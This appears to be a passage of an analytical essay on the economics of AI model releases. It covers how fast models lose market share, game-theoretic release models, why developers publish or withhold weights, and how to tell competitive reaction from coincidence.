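In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast AI models lose customers. They combined weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to most developers' models through one interface, with test scores and release dates from Artificial Analysis. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

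A version counted as "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it arrived. The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from rival developers.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model loses about 5% of its market share a week if it does not improve while its rivals do. At that rate, a developer that holds back a finished model for two weeks would lose about a tenth of its share, and one that waits 90 days would lose about half. The loss in dollars is smaller because the market is growing. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a large company with a contract can. A developer that sells hosted access and holds back only the weights avoids most of this loss.

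The same data suggest that having the newest good model attracts more users than having been first. Qi's release game assumed that the first firm to release permanently keeps its larger share of users, but on OpenRouter no developer keeps that lead for long. A developer that releases second with a better model can expect to win many of the users, so it has less reason to rush out a weak one.

The effect of any single release on a rival is also hard to detect. A version's revenue share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a competitor launched a comparable model, and by 21% in the rare months without such a launch. Developers face almost constant pressure, and one more launch makes little noticeable difference to their sales.

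### One week behind a rival

Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined. It launched 8 of the 30 frontier versions released in that period, and its median launch came one week after a rival's. They interpret this as a sign that Anthropic keeps its lead by responding to competitors, but they say their accounting can't separate its responses from its rivals' gains.

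A median gap of one week is short, but with only eight launches it could be a coincidence. Other developers launched 22 frontier versions in 116 weeks, or about one every five weeks, so a launch on a random date would typically come three or four weeks after the most recent one. Because the data are weekly, a gap of one week or less means that the rival launched in the same week or the week before. For the median to be that short, at least four of the eight launches must have such a gap. If launch dates were random, that would happen about 22% of the time, and five or more launches would have such a gap about 7% of the time.

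If Anthropic was reacting, it could only have chosen when to launch a model it had already finished, because nobody trains a frontier model in a week. That kind of reaction matters for the option value of waiting, since a developer with a finished model could use the time for more tests. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a company might be slower to publish weights because it can't take them back.

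### Why a planner would release more often

Zhang and colleagues also used their estimates to build a game in which two identical developers decide each month whether to put a new version on sale, at a fixed cost, or keep the old one while the technology improves. The better a version is compared with its rival, the more it earns. The researchers compared the outcome with what two colluding firms would do to maximise their joint profit, and with what a planner who also counts customers' gains would do.

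| Cost of one release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per firm each year, colluding | Competing | Chosen by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

Between costs of 1% and 3%, the competing firms never settle into a stable pattern. At the costs where they do settle, they take turns leading and never release in the same month. At the two lower costs, each releases one or two months after the other. The game runs in monthly steps, so it can't produce a one-week gap like Anthropic's.

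In this game, competing firms release more often than colluding ones, as the preemption view holds. The planner would choose still more releases, because customers gain more from each improvement than they pay for. This is compatible with the claim that racing makes release too early, because the planner adds up profits, customers' gains and costs but leaves out harm from misuse. Safety work appears only as part of the cost of a release. Nobody learns anything by waiting, and every new version is ready as soon as a firm decides to sell it.

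Frequent releases are also compatible with long testing. A developer that tested several models at once could publish one every month after testing each for three months.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much harm from misuse would overturn the result. If the expected harm is the same for every release, it affects the planner just as a higher release cost would. Suppose that a release costs the firms 0.6% of annual revenue and does expected harm worth another 3.4%, which the firms ignore. The planner then faces a cost of 4% and wants four releases a year, as many as the competing firms make. If customers respond more strongly to price, as another of Zhang and colleagues' estimates implies, the planner wants only three. In a market worth $100 billion a year, a harm of 3.4% is $3.4 billion per release, which could be a 1% chance of a $340 billion disaster. Whether competing firms release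 too often therefore depends on the risk of misuse, which can't be estimated from sales data.

### Who gains by publishing weights

The race on OpenRouter is mostly to sell access to models. A company that publishes its weights needs some other reason to do so, and that reason affects how much it minds releasing second.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a research race in which each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival. A developer that opens its model moves forward because outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and come to work for it. Its rivals also move forward because they can study and build on the model. It opens if

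δ > max(rivals' positions if it opens) − max(rivals' positions if it stays closed),

where δ is its own gain from opening.

Suppose developers A, B and C stand at 100, 95 and 80, and each would gain 3 by opening. A's model would move B forward by 4, which would cut A's lead from 5 to 4, so A stays closed. C's model is weaker and would move A forward by only, say, 1, so C narrows its gap with A from 20 to 18 by opening. A's model might help C far more than it helps B, but A wouldn't mind as long as C remained behind B.

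This formalizes the idea that developers release weights when they are behind and withhold them when they are ahead. It assumes that leaders learn little from weaker models. A developer that was behind but had found a much cheaper way to train could teach the leader a lot, so by this rule it might withhold its weights.

The model also predicts that developers react little to each other. A rival's decision to open changes a developer's own decision only if it changes who the best rival is. With two developers, each has only one rival, so neither's choice depends on the other's. Both could open in the same month because they had reached the same position, without either responding to the other. Mladenovic and colleagues have each developer choose once, with no release dates, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the choice comes during development. The model therefore predicts who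 will publish, but not how long a developer will withhold finished weights.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major models by their scores on a widely used test. When a model scored ten points out of 100 higher than the best open model of the time, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Companies were less likely to open their models than non-profit developers, though the largest technology companies were more likely to than other companies. These are correlations up to early 2025, and rivalry may not explain them, because a company that fears misuse would also hold back its best models.

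In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate what openness is worth to the companies that choose it. They followed 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many new models outsiders built on each. Only Qwen showed a clear short-term benefit. Jamison and Yu concluded that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that the rest of the return comes later, when the company uses outsiders' work on one model to improve the next.

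This estimate is weaker than it sounds. Nobody can observe the costs of openness, so Jamison and Yu inferred them by assuming that each company chose the degree of openness that benefited it most. Any openness that short-term gains can't explain must then come from long-term gains, because the model includes no other motive. Their calculation also sets the short-term value of each adopter at 2.5 in the first step but estimates it at 0.03 in the second. They tried to reconcile the two values, but the procedure was unstable. And since all 95 models had published weights, the differences in openness were in licences, training data and documentation. The study is therefore better evidence of how open companies make their open models than of why they publish weights at all.

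If the long-term motive is real, a short delay should matter little. Jamison and Yu put the time between major model generations at six to nine months, so a two-week pause would remove 5% to 8% of the time outsiders have to contribute to the next generation. Other motives leave just as much room for delay. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes Nvidia as publishing models to sell hardware, IBM to sell consulting and software, and Alibaba to bring customers to its cloud business. None of these companies loses much if a competitor releases weights a week earlier.

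### Three companies that changed course

Amazon fits the pattern best. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open models at its 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count and weaker than the best Chinese open model. A company can't charge much for access to a model like that, so it gives up little by publishing it. But Amazon also rents out the computers on which people run open models, so it would have a reason to publish the weights even if Ergo were ahead.

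Moonshot only partly fits the expectation that a developer will become more restrictive as it catches up and has more to protect. RedMonk reports that it put Kimi K3 under a stricter licence than K2. But Moonshot still published K3's weights, and it published those of K3.1 Pro when that model was only 64 days behind the closed frontier.

Meta is the hardest case for the theory. It published the largest Llama 3.1 model when that model was only 71 days behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than Kimi K3's two years later. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and called it "not suitable for open sourcing". None of the leading models in the test results RedMonk cites is Meta's, so the company seems to have closed its models without first taking the lead. In August it promised the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Spark's outputs, then announced a newer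 version before publishing the first. RedMonk suspects that weak finances and the fear that rivals would train on the models' outputs explain some of these retreats from open release. Alibaba released a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but kept a restrictive licence for the large version. Both companies may be following a simpler rule of giving away small models while protecting large ones.

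The pattern is therefore a tendency with large exceptions. Where it holds, it works against a frontier developer that wants to study a model before publishing it. That developer has the most to learn, because nobody has released anything as capable, while the companies behind it lose less by publishing and have less reason to wait. Those companies need time to catch up, though, and if they grow more protective as they do, fewer of them will publish once their weights are comparable. Moonshot's record suggests that a developer shouldn't count on its rivals becoming more protective.

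Companies that publish weights also have a commercial reason to wait a little. Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open models and found that developers typically charged 3.7 times as much for access as the cheapest outside company hosting the same weights. Customers can't switch to a cheaper host until the weights are out. RedMonk thinks that delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights once came mostly from safety reviews and are now more often commercial. By its count, Chinese developers usually release weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers often take a hundred days or more. Because the delay is so similar across Chinese companies, it looks more like a convention than a series of responses to rivals.

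### Reaction, common causes or coincidence

Releases come in clusters. In Zhang and colleagues' data, versions in the top quarter for capability came out at an average rate of 0.54 a week. If they had come out independently, about 42% of weeks would have had at least one. Only 24% did, so two or more must often have come out in the same week.

That still isn't evidence of a race, because one developer often launches several models at once, as Qwen did in July 2025. If models typically came in pairs from the same company, and the pairs arrived at random, about 24% of weeks would also have at least one pair. Detecting reactions between companies requires counting each company's launch once, however many models it includes.

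Different companies' releases can also cluster because of a shared cause. If three developers receive a new generation of chips in the same month and each needs about half a year to train on them, they will finish within weeks of each other even if none knows what the others are doing. A published training method can have the same effect, and so can politics. According to RedMonk, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A threat like that gives every Chinese developer a reason to publish sooner, whatever its competitors do.

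Developers can produce a steady stream of releases without reacting to each other. In a simpler part of Zhang and colleagues' model, each developer ignores its rivals' timing and launches whenever its unreleased improvements are large enough to justify the cost. If three developers each released every three months, on different dates, there would be one release a month on average. An observer could easily mistake these independent releases for responses to each other.

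The best evidence would be developers' internal planning documents, which would show the release date planned before a rival's launch and whether it changed afterwards. If rivals had already planned to release at about the same time, a common cause is more likely. If a developer moved its date earlier within days of a surprise from a rival, and cancelled tests to meet the new date, that would be direct evidence of preemption.

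Outsiders know something about OpenAI's plans in two cases. It kept to its staged schedule for GPT-2 after the students at Brown University published their copy, and it released gpt-oss later than planned after Kimi K2 appeared. It didn't move its release forward in either case. These are only two cases from one company, which had little left to gain by being first in either. OpenAI did react to open models on a longer timescale, since it decided to publish weights again a couple of months after DeepSeek's success. Companies may well respond to each other much more when deciding whether to publish than when choosing the week.

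Researchers without access to internal schedules could test whether developers react to each other by studying delays that have nothing to do with competition. Suppose a fire at a data centre holds up one developer for two months. Its rivals would then take longer over their own releases if they had been reacting to it, and otherwise keep to their dates. Industry-wide delays, such as those caused by a chip shortage, would be no use because they affect every developer directly.

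Promised release dates, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3, offer another test. Developers trying to preempt a rival should release comparable weights just before its promised date, while those who prefer to learn from the rival's release should wait until some weeks after it. If developers set their schedules independently, neither pattern should appear. Moonshot and Z.ai have announced some release dates in advance, but it would take many more to distinguish a pattern from chance.

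Until somebody collects this evidence, a developer can work out how likely a rival's reaction would have to be to change its decision. In the earlier example of a possibly harmful model, a developer that wants to be first should wait as long as the chance of being beaten is below 58%. If comparable weights are 95 days away on average, the chance of being beaten during a two-week wait is 14%. If launching the hosted version might also provoke a rival with finished weights to publish them immediately, the chance of that happening would have to be about 51% before the developer should give up the two-week wait, or about 42% for a 30-day wait.
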